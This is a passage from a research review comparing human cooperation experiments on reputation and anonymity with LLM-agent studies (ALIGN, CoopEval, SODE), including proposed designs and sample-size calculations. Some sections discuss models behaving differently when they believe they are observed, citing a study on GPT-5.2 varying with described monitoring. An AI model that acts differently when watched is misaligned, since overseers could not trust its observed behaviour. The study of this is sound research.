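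Russell, Stoilova and Dosoftei (2020), in *Cooperation through image scoring*, repeated the experiment with 60 players and got the same result. Recipients who were given a donation had scores 0.92 points above their group's average, and those who were refused one had scores 0.46 points below it. The effect was not very robust, since in a second analysis of the same decisions it was significant only after the researchers adjusted scores for the group average and excluded players who always or never gave. But they also found nine earlier experiments with the same basic design, all of which supported the original finding.

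Generous players in the repeat experiment did not end up richer. The correlation between a player's final score and income was −0.14, too weak to distinguish from zero. Players' income depended much more on how often the computer happened to pick them as a recipient.

These experiments show that people use a record when they have one, but not how much they would give without one, because the donors always saw the scores. Donors also knew that later donors would see their choices, so they may have given to generous recipients to reward them or to look good themselves.

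### Hiding only the donor's own record

Engelmann and Fischbacher (2004), in *Indirect Reciprocity and Strategic Reputation Building in an Experimental Helping Game*, separated these two motives. They had five groups of 16 students play 80 rounds. In every round, the computer paired the students at random, and the donor in each pair could give up 6 points to give the recipient 15. A public score showed what a player had done in the last five turns as donor. Half the players had a public score in the first 40 rounds and the other half in the last 40, and everyone knew this from the start. A donor whose choices stayed private could therefore meet a recipient whose record was visible.

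| Share of donors who helped | Recipient has a public score | Recipient has no public score |
|---|---|---|
| Donor has a public score | 74% | 69% |
| Donor has no public score | 37% | 32% |

Donors helped 37 percentage points more often when their own choices were public, whether or not they could see the recipient's record. Seeing the record changed how often they helped by only 5 points on average, because they treated unknown recipients about as well as typical ones.

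The content of the recipient's record mattered far more. In a straight-line fit to choices involving recipients with a full five-turn record, private donors were estimated to help recipients who had always helped 49 to 93 percentage points more often, depending on the group, than recipients who had never helped. For public donors, the difference was only 30 to 62 points. A public donor who refuses a stingy recipient damages their own score, which is the weakness of image scoring described earlier. The difference between public and private donors was not significant when the analysis included recipients with shorter records.

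The averages combine participants who behaved very differently. Of the 80 participants, 20 never helped when their choices were private but helped several times when their choices were public. Another 23 generally helped at least twice as often in public as in private. Four people always helped and one never did, whether their choices were public or private.

Players benefited from a good score because other players rewarded it, even though everyone knew when the game would end. Under that condition, standard theory predicts that selfish players would never help, even in public. Engelmann and Fischbacher estimate that a player gained about 2.4 points per round by keeping a score of four out of five, compared with 1.9 for a perfect score and nothing for a score of zero. Four out of five was also the most common public score, while the most common private score was zero. Many players seem to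 have worked out roughly how much they gained by being generous.

The 32% who helped when neither side had a public score are harder to explain by self-interest. Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest that they acted from altruism or a wish to increase the total payoff. But in a group of only 16 people, donors might also have hoped that their help would be passed on and eventually come back to them, so the 32% is best treated as an upper limit on help given without hope of return.

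### Reputations that carry over to another game

A good reputation can also motivate people to contribute in a public goods game if it earns them help elsewhere. *Reputation helps solve the ‘tragedy of the commons’* (Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck, 2002) tested this with 114 students in groups of six. In public goods rounds, each player could put 2.50 German marks into a pool that the experimenters doubled and divided equally. In helping rounds, a donor could give up 2.50 marks so that another player received 4. Everyone played under a made-up name, and donors saw what a recipient had done in both games.

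Ten groups alternated between a public goods game and a helping game, and their contributions to the pool stayed high for all eight public goods rounds. The other nine groups played their eight public goods rounds in a row, and their contributions declined. Players who had refused to contribute were more likely to be refused help in the next helping round.

All groups then played four more public goods rounds. The researchers told about half of them that no more helping rounds would follow. Names and contributions stayed on the screen, but players could no longer earn help through a good reputation. Contributions fell in these groups but not in the groups that might still face another helping round. Milinski and colleagues write that contributions then "drop quickly to zero", but their graph's scale starts at 35%, so the plotted averages were well above zero.

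The announcement may also have made it easier for players to think about their own interests, because they no longer had to keep track of two games. Semmann (2003), in *Human Cooperative Behavior*, addressed this possibility by keeping both games and giving each of 120 students two made-up names. Players used the first name in every helping round and in some public goods rounds. They used the second only in public goods rounds, and Semmann told them that donors would never see what they had done under it.

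| Order of names in the public goods rounds | Contributed under the linked name | Contributed under the unlinked name |
|---|---|---|
| Linked name first | 63.0% | 43.7% |
| Unlinked name first | 66.0% | 48.2% |

Contributions changed in the expected direction in both orders, so fatigue or practice can't explain the result. The payouts Semmann reports for the groups that started with the linked name imply a larger gap, about 70% against 42%, so one of the two sets of figures for those groups probably contains an error. The two sets agree for the other order.

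Players were still partly identifiable under the second name because it stayed the same from round to round and appeared next to their contributions. Group members could still recognise a free-rider and respond by contributing less, so some of the 44% to 48% that remained may have been strategic.

### Faces and amounts

Clean Up removed identities and contribution records together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Andreoni and Petrie (2004), in *Public goods experiments without confidentiality*, varied them separately. Students played 40 rounds in groups of five, changing groups every eight rounds. Each student had 20 tokens per round and earned 2 cents for each token they kept, while each token they contributed earned every member of the group 1 cent. Everyone saw the group's total contribution. Some also saw photographs of the other members, a list of individual contributions, or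 both.

| What players saw besides the total | Average share contributed | Contributed nothing | Contributed everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3% | 39.8% of the time | 7.3% of the time |
| Individual contributions | 26.9% | 46.3% | 9.8% |
| Photographs | 39.5% | 22.4% | 11.9% |
| Photographs with contributions | 48.1% | 21.9% | 20.0% |

Only the combination raised average contributions significantly above the first row. When players see a list of amounts without names or faces, they can tell that somebody is free-riding, but they can't blame or credit anyone for a particular contribution. The photographs alone seem to have discouraged people from giving nothing, even though no one could link a face to an amount.

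The significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence. Andreoni and Petrie treated each student's average as a separate observation, but students in the same session played together and could have influenced each other's choices. The condition in the first row had only one session, with 20 students.

Two further conditions give better evidence that people wanted credit for giving. In one, players could contribute to either of two pools with identical payoffs. Players could see how much each person gave to one pool, but only the total for the other. They put 52.8% of their tokens into the visible pool and 3.0% into the anonymous one. One participant advised never using the anonymous pool, because others would assume the missing tokens had gone into private savings.

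In the other condition, the screen showed only whether each member had given 0–14 tokens or 15–20. The share of contributions of exactly 15 tokens, just enough to get into the higher category, rose from 12% to 32%. But about a fifth of contributions were still the full 20 tokens, which earned no more credit than 15.

A photograph is a much stronger identity cue than any given to the artificial agents in these games. The participants were students at the same university and might meet again outside the laboratory, so a bad impression made in the game could affect them later. Agents with names like Luke or Agent 3 have no contact with each other outside the game.

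### The same group or a new one

*Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988) found that people gave more when their group changed every round than when it stayed the same. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people cooperate because their partners will respond later. In the experiment, "Partners" stayed in the same group of five for ten rounds, while a computer reshuffled 20 "Strangers" into new groups after every round. Each player had 50 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned half its value to every group member, including the giver.

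Strangers contributed 20.7 tokens on average and Partners 16.6. The two groups started almost level, at 25.4 and 24.1 tokens. By the tenth round, Strangers were giving 12.2 and Partners 5.8, and 70% of Partners gave nothing.

In one of the two sessions, Andreoni then unexpectedly restarted the game. Partners went back to contributing about as much as they had in the first round. Strangers gave slightly more for one round, and then their contributions began falling again. The Partners evidently hadn't stopped giving just because they had learned that free-riding earned them more.

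Later experiments produced conflicting results on which arrangement leads to more giving. Croson (1996), in *Partners and strangers revisited*, used groups of four and found that Partners gave more. Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, reviewed 13 comparisons from several countries. Strangers gave more in four, Partners in five, and there was no difference in the other four. One explanation they discuss is that changing groups makes people's choices more erratic without changing what they want, which could push the average either way.

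These results don't show that reputation is unimportant in lasting groups, because nobody in Andreoni's experiment could build a personal reputation. Players saw only their group's total contribution and didn't know which people in the room belonged to their group. Partners could therefore respond only to the group as a whole.

Some anonymous giving may also be a mistake. Andreoni and Croson describe an experiment that paid people according to how their earnings ranked against others'. Mutual cooperation doesn't improve anyone's rank, so a player who understood the rules had no reason to contribute, whether from self-interest or kindness. Some players still contributed, and from those contributions Andreoni attributed at least a third of the cooperation in the ordinary game to confusion and at least 43% to a preference for cooperating.

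### Hiding choices from the experimenter

Even when other players learn nothing about them, participants may want to impress the researcher. Experimenters study this mostly with the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and another has to accept the split. The giver has no strategic reason to share within the game, but it isn't a social dilemma, because the recipient gains only what the giver loses.

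Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, questioned whether generous offers in such games reflect a taste for fairness. Hoffman's group later used double-blind procedures, in which even the experimenter can't tell who gave what. According to a summary by the Experimental Economics Center (2006), the researchers took the results mostly as evidence of self-interest, although a few people still sent considerable amounts. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) reports that about 40% of people gave something in Hoffman's fully anonymous game.

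In one of Koch and Normann's (2006) conditions, recipients didn't know where the money came from or even that they were part of an experiment. Koch and Normann conclude that people who give in such settings do so for purely internal reasons.

It is less clear whether hiding choices from the experimenter reduces giving. Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, point out that earlier studies used different methods and had mixed results. They varied only this kind of anonymity in three widely used games and found no significant effect in any of them.

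People can check a promise of anonymity in ways that a language model can't. Semmann had each participant choose a cable from a knotted bunch to connect their own answer buttons, and afterwards mixed up the cables in front of everyone. A model has only the wording of the prompt as evidence, and the researcher does record every answer.

### People and agents side by side

These are the closest matches between the human experiments and the agent experiments described earlier:

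| What differed between conditions | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's record and own visibility, both present or both absent | Helping fell from 74% to 32% | o4-mini fell from 98% to 0%, GPT-4o Mini from 99% to 36% |
| Own visibility only | Helping fell from 74% to 37% | Small reasoning models cooperated 12 points less |
| Colours and contribution bars in Clean Up | Cleaning fell by 15% | Cleaning fell by 29% |

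The first row compares Engelmann and Fischbacher's students with the agents in ALIGN, the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues told the agents to be selfish, an instruction the students never got, which may explain why o4-mini and five other models stopped cooperating completely when the students did not.

People helped as often as they did despite a weaker incentive, since recipients in the human game gained only 2.5 times what the donor gave up, compared with five times in ALIGN. The human game also had a known end, and when ALIGN's game had one, o4-mini helped in just 2% of cases even with gossip. However, the students had more opportunity to profit from a good score, because they had many turns as donor and each ALIGN agent had only four.

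GPT-4o Mini's rate of 36% is close to the human average of 32%, but the similarity may be superficial. The human average combines people who never helped in private, people who always did, and many in between. The agents in each ALIGN population were copies of one model, so a rate of 36% means that the same model helped only some of the time.

In the second row, SODE's small models reacted much less than people to the loss of an audience. But the students' public score earned them help for up to 40 rounds, while SODE's models played only one. Students playing a single round might have ignored the audience too. Both people and models gave more to partners with good records, even when nobody would learn of it.

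In the Clean Up comparison, people and agents played almost the same game. However, because of how Hughes and colleagues trained and rewarded the agents, the larger fall among agents doesn't mean that they cared more than people about being seen.

Andreoni's Partners and Li and Shirado's ten-round public goods game are the best match for comparing overall generosity under anonymity. In both, a fixed group saw only its overall level of contributions, and givers got back half of each unit they contributed. People contributed 33% of their tokens on average, and groups of o1 agents cooperated about 20% of the time. By the tenth round, people's contributions had fallen to 12%. So o1 was less generous than people were at the start, but not clearly less generous than people who had played for a while. The measures differ a little, because people could contribute any amount and the models had to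 give everything or nothing.

In one-off public goods games, people also contribute more than some models and less than others. Andreoni notes that they typically contribute about half of what would be best for the group. In Li and Shirado's version, GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time and o1 20%. The recent models in CoopEval contributed almost nothing, but Tewolde and colleagues had told them to maximise their own points.

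No human result is a good match for CoopEval's finding that cooperation fell when agents changed partners. Andreoni's players saw no individual records in either condition, whereas CoopEval's agents saw their current partners' past moves after every change. Tewolde and colleagues mention one related human experiment, which is at most a partial counterpart. In that 2001 study, Martin Dufwenberg and others tested direct reciprocity against one type of indirect reciprocity.

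*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* gave models the same instructions as people, but only the people could win real money. Averaged over all conditions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated the most, at 57%, and GPT-4o the least, at 43%, with people and Gemini 2.0 Flash in between. In the last round against generous partners, hiding a good reputation lowered cooperation by 4 percentage points among people and by 0 to 20 points among the models.

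## What a fall or no fall in cooperation shows

Several kinds of agent would stop cooperating once they lost their reputations, not just those that had been cooperating for the sake of reputation. An agent that keeps cooperating isn't necessarily generous, either. To tell these agents apart, an experimenter has to work out what each would do and then add conditions in which they would behave differently.

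### Four kinds of agent

- A strategic agent cooperates only when it expects to gain by it.
- A conditional cooperator does what it expects its partner to do.
- An unconditional cooperator always cooperates.
- A pattern follower does what players usually do in the texts it learned from, whether or not their reasons apply.

Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every round and doesn't know when the game will end. It sees each partner's record, most of the records are good, and later partners will see its own. All four kinds of agent would probably cooperate. The table shows what each would do after a single change to this setup, assuming the agent has already learned its behaviour and the population is too large for contagious retaliation to be a threat.

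| Change | Strategic agent | Conditional cooperator | Unconditional cooperator | Pattern follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity cues hidden, records kept | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Probably cooperates |
| Partner's record hidden | Cooperates | Acts on its guess about strangers | Cooperates | Depends on the wording |
| Agent's own choices hidden | Defects | Cooperates with partners it trusts | Cooperates | Depends on the wording |
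| Everything hidden, one round | Defects | Acts on its guess about strangers | Cooperates | Probably defects, as textbook players do |
| One private round, partner certain to cooperate | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | Probably defects |
| One private round, partner certain to defect | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Probably defects |
| One private round, cooperating always earns more | Cooperates | Acts on its guess about strangers | Cooperates | May still defect |

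When an experimenter hides everything at once, strategic agents, pattern followers and pessimistic conditional cooperators all defect, so a fall in cooperation doesn't show which of these an agent is. Optimistic conditional cooperators and unconditional cooperators both keep cooperating, so steady cooperation doesn't show that an agent would help a partner who exploits it.

Hiding only the agent's own choices is more informative, because it gives a strategic agent a reason to stop cooperating without changing what a conditional cooperator knows about its partner. Private rounds with a fixed partner help distinguish these types further. Only an unconditional cooperator helps a partner that is certain to defect. If cooperating always earns more, a strategic agent switches to cooperation, while a pattern follower may keep defecting.

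### Which kind some models resemble

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* comes close to these conditions because it uses scripted partners and includes a harmony game, in which cooperating always yields a higher payoff. The models also rated how likely their partner was to cooperate before each decision.

GPT-5.2 looks strategic, because it defected against every generous partner in the last round but cooperated throughout the harmony game. Gemini 3 Flash looks more like a conditional cooperator. In the last round with generous partners of unknown reputation, it always cooperated with neutral-faced ones (trust rating 0.97) and rarely with competitive-faced ones (0.60). Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round even with the generous partners it trusted least (0.77). But the models generally defected against extortionate partners in the last round,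 so Claude is probably a conditional cooperator too, with a lower trust threshold than Gemini's.

Some older models copied their partners even when this lowered their own payoff. In the harmony game, GPT-4o once defected again even though cooperating would have earned it more. It explained that defecting seemed safer because the partner had a competitive reputation and both players had just defected.

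The clearest evidence of pattern following comes from Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. He ran twelve small open-weight models through classic experiments, then changed the payoffs so that the well-known human behaviour was no longer profitable. In one experiment, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, yet people often turn down offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf gave responders 40 points for rejecting, so a selfish responder should reject anything below 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 10 to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the human one. Only the one model with reasoning training switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point.

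In a ten-round dilemma with payoffs that made cooperation the better choice in every round, Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of the last rounds. People often defect at the end of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and the model seems to have reproduced this pattern without the incentive to defect. Three of the ten models tested showed this pattern.

A drop in cooperation in the last round is therefore weaker evidence of strategy than it looks. Pattern following is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's last-round defection, given how it behaved in the harmony game. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's games, and a similar test would check whether it still cooperates in the last round when cooperating gives it the higher payoff.

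Experimenters can't easily screen out pattern followers by asking models whether they recognise the game. In Bin Tareaf's tests, the models' answers did not predict any of their behaviour. Disguising the game may not work either. Tewolde and colleagues called the options A0 and A1 and left out the game's name, but Gemini 3 Flash still identified it as a classic prisoner's dilemma.

### What else changes with the cue

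Being able to identify each other also helps group members coordinate, for example in sharing the cleaning in Clean Up. A group may therefore do worse under anonymity even if nobody has become more selfish. An experimenter could limit this effect by showing how many members are cleaning without showing who they are. The donation game avoids the problem because the donor has nobody to coordinate with.

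Anonymity can also change what an agent expects of others. Suppose a conditional cooperator cooperates as often as it expects its partner to. If anonymity lowers its estimate from 80% to 50%, its cooperation falls by 30 percentage points, even though reputation played no part in its choices. Experimenters can address this by using scripted partners that behave identically in both conditions and telling the agent so, because it can't learn this in a single round. They can also ask for the agent's estimate, but they should ask a separate copy of the model, since the question may influence the choice.

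Expectations can change for reasons unrelated to payoffs or reputation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compared English and Vietnamese prompts for the same ten-round public goods game. Cooperation began at about 40% to 60% in both languages but fell faster in Vietnamese. The paper suggests the models interpreted early free-riding more pessimistically in Vietnamese. However, each average covers only six to ten runs.

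Groups of conditional cooperators can also stop contributing even when reputation isn't removed. In Bin Tareaf's simulation of a standard model of such players, contributions fell from 48% of the endowment to 7% over ten rounds. An experimenter who removes reputation halfway through a game therefore needs a second group that keeps it, or they will blame the removal for a decline that would have happened anyway.

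Prompts that order a model to be selfish create a different problem, because they may replace the motives it would otherwise have had. Bin Tareaf found that a self-interested persona reduced cooperation to zero in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B, which had always cooperated without it. The remedy is to run every condition with different goals, such as maximising the model's own points or everyone's points, and also with no stated goal. If removing reputation matters only under the selfish instruction, the experiment has mostly measured how well the model follows that instruction.

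Changing the cue may also change the length of the prompt or what the payoffs appear to be. The reputation points in SODE's public notice could look like part of the payoff, and ALIGN's growing message log makes the prompt longer. Experimenters can leave out the points and, when they remove the log, replace it with equally long messages about an unrelated game.

Even trivial changes to a prompt can have large effects. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two options, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 points less and Llama 3.1 8B 40 points less. Such large drops were uncommon, and changes of format alone had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, compared with 56 of 111 for changes of content. But both drops are much larger than the 12-point effect of an audience in SODE. An experimenter should randomise the order of the options, use several wordings, and check that removing reputation has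 a larger effect than changing the wording.

### Promises a model may not believe

Experimenters read every answer, so a promise that nobody will ever know what the model chose is false. A model trained on descriptions of such experiments may doubt the promise. If it then keeps cooperating to protect its image, its cooperation won't fall, and it will look as though it doesn't care about its image.

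The models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* correctly answered every question in a quiz on the rules, including anonymity. This shows that they could repeat the instructions, but not that they believed them.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* gives some reason to take the problem seriously, since GPT-5.2's writing style varied with how its prompt described observation. But most pairwise differences between conditions were not statistically significant, including the one between monitoring by researchers and complete isolation.

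The simplest remedy is to tell the model, truthfully, that no other player will learn of its choice but that the researchers will keep a record. The researchers are then an audience in both conditions, so any difference between the conditions reflects the loss of the other players as an audience. The comparison doesn't show how the model would behave with no audience at all. Testing that would require a task that doesn't look like an experiment.

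The experimenter could check how much the model still doubts the promise of anonymity by showing the same prompt to separate copies of the model and asking who is likely to see the choice. If cooperation is higher under the wordings these copies trust least, disbelief is probably hiding part of the effect of anonymity.

### Why three studies disagree

Without reputation, cooperation nearly disappeared in ALIGN and CoopEval, but SODE's reasoning models cooperated in 60% of trials. The three experiments differ in many ways. The temptation row gives a player's gain from defecting divided by each player's gain from mutual cooperation.

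| | ALIGN, no gossip | CoopEval, single game | SODE, no reputation cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the prompt | Own expected payoff only | Own total points | None in the published template |
| Game | Donation game over many rounds | Four dilemmas, one round each | Prisoner's dilemma, one round |
| Names of the options | "cooperate" and "defect" | "A0" and "A1" | "C" and "D" |
| Temptation | 0.25 | 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | 0.5 to 1 |
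| Models | Eight, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Five, with 7 to 12 billion parameters |
| Cooperation | 0% in six models, 8% and 36% in the others | Average score of 0.07 | 60% (reasoning), 20% (instruction-tuned) |

Chance can't explain the whole gap, even though SODE's set contained only ten trials without a cue. If the 60% means six answers out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. That is too wide to show that SODE's reasoning models cooperate more than its instruction-tuned ones, but it excludes rates near zero.

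Payoffs don't explain it either. ALIGN gave agents by far the weakest temptation to defect, so payoffs alone should have produced the most cooperation there.

The stated goal is the most likely explanation, because the template that Jung and colleagues print for their single-round test is the only one that doesn't tell the agent to pursue its own payoff.

Results for Qwen3-8B, one of SODE's reasoning models, support this explanation. Bin Tareaf gave it a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as SODE's, and the selfish persona reduced its cooperation from 100% to 0%. Asking it instead to reason step by step before answering reduced cooperation by 99 percentage points. CoopEval gave most of its models both a selfish goal and a request to reason step by step. The comparison is imperfect because Bin Tareaf switched off the model's built-in reasoning mode, which SODE used.

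In one of SODE's repeated games, where the prompt did set a goal, Qwen3-8B calculated that defecting earns more however likely the partner is to cooperate. Its cooperation elsewhere is therefore unlikely to come from miscalculating the payoffs. However, the 60% is a group average and may come mainly from the other two reasoning models.

The games may also have contributed. In a prisoner's dilemma, a conditional cooperator can match the move it expects from its partner, but the recipient in a donation game makes no move. Refusing to donate also means doing nothing, which models may do more readily than choose a harmful action. Affonso cites experiments on moral decisions in which models' bias towards inaction was 45 percentage points, compared with 5 in people. Nobody has shown that this bias affects donation games.

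The little cooperation that remained in CoopEval may not reflect generosity. The models assigned a percentage to each option, and the program picked one at random according to those percentages. GPT-4o, which accounted for most of the cooperation, sometimes identified defecting as the better choice but still split its percentages between the options to "stay unpredictable".

No model appears in more than one of the three studies, so their results can't separate the effect of the models from that of the prompts. Running SODE's five models on CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, with and without the instruction to maximise points, would do much to separate the two. Running CoopEval's models with SODE's template would show whether larger models also cooperate when they aren't given a goal.

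### How many trials a test needs

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether cooperation rises from a rate p₁ in private to p₂ in public. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. The number of independent trials needed in each condition is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Adding SODE's audience effects to the groups' rates without a cue gives these comparisons, with reasoning models in the first row and instruction-tuned models in the second:

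| Private rate | Public rate | Independent trials needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.716 | about 260 |
| 0.20 | 0.239 | about 1,760 |

The second effect is about a third as large, and the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the effect size. These private rates are only illustrations, because SODE measured its audience effects in trials that also showed a partner's record. If the instruction-tuned models' private rate in those trials was closer to 50%, the second comparison would need about 2,570 trials per condition.

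SODE's roughly 500 trials per notice are enough to detect the larger effect, but they give only about a 32% chance of detecting the smaller one. Even if both instruction-tuned models completed every trial, there would be only 1,000 per notice.

Showing that cooperation did not fall requires a different test, because a non-significant difference may only mean that the experiment was too small. Bin Tareaf used an equivalence test to compare models with people. In this test, the experimenter decides in advance on a margin within which a difference would be too small to matter. Two groups count as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lies entirely within that margin. If the true cooperation rate is 60% in both conditions, an experimenter needs about 410 trials per condition to establish equivalence within 10 points, and about 1,640 to establish it within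 5.

These numbers hold only if the trials are independent, and decisions within one game usually aren't. ALIGN's five runs gave 180 decisions per model, but all the agents in a run read the same messages, and one early refusal can influence everyone who follows. Gemini's cooperation rate of 0.60 with gossip had a standard error of 0.22, about what five independent yes-or-no decisions would give, even though it came from 180. Zhu and colleagues also set the models' temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, so repeating an identical prompt adds almost no information.

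Adding runs improves statistical precision more than adding rounds. If decisions within a run have a correlation of 0.1, a run of 36 decisions gives as much information as eight independent ones, because 36/(1 + 35 × 0.1) = 8. An experimenter would then need about 33 runs per condition to match 260 independent trials.

### A design that separates the explanations

A stronger experiment would give agents a reputation, take away one channel of it, restore that channel, and compare them with agents that never had it. The donation game suits this design, with a random end and scripted partners. Three groups of agents would play three phases each:

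| Group | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Later partners see the agent's choices | Choices hidden | Choices visible again |
| Constant reputation | Choices visible | Choices visible | Choices visible |
| No reputation | Choices hidden | Choices hidden | Choices hidden |

While an agent's choices are visible, its partners help it if it helped on its last turn as donor. Once its choices are hidden, they help it as often as in the first phase, regardless of what it does. The agent therefore has no reason to think its partners have become less generous, but it no longer gains anything by helping. In the group without reputation, partners help at that rate throughout. When the removal group receives a notice about visibility, the other groups receive an irrelevant notice of the same length.

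Suppose the removal group helps 90% of the time in the first phase, 55% in the second and 88% in the third. The group with a constant reputation stays near 90%, and the group without one stays at 30%. The second-phase rate of 90% then divides into three parts:

- 35 points (90 − 55) depended on the agent's choices being visible at the time.
- 25 points (55 − 30) carried over from having had a reputation earlier.
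- 30 points appeared without any reputation.

Restoring visibility matters because cooperation can decline for other reasons. If cooperation stayed at 55% in the third phase, the removal might have started a lasting decline, and the experimenter could no longer attribute the whole 35-point fall to what was visible at the time.

The 25 points that carried over could be habit. For reinforcement-learning agents, the experimenter could check this by running the second phase with learning off and then with it on, as in the test proposed for Clean Up. A language model's weights don't change during the game, but its earlier moves are still in the prompt, and it could be continuing their pattern. The experimenter could check this by starting the second phase in a new conversation, without the earlier rounds.

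The 30 points that appeared without reputation could come from conditional cooperators, unconditional cooperators or pattern followers. Private rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against partners certain to cooperate or certain to defect would help tell these apart, as would a version in which cooperating always earns more.

The experimenter would then repeat the procedure for the other two channels, hiding the partner's record in one set of runs and the identity cue in another, and would test each channel under each of the three objectives. That makes nine combinations with three groups each. Detecting a difference as large as 90% versus 55% would take fewer than 30 runs per group, even if each run counts as a single yes-or-no observation, so the whole experiment would take about 800 runs. Detecting an effect as small as the 12 points in SODE would take about 7,000 runs in total. Bin Tareaf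 completed 9,115 runs on a single consumer graphics card, so even the larger version is practical with small models.
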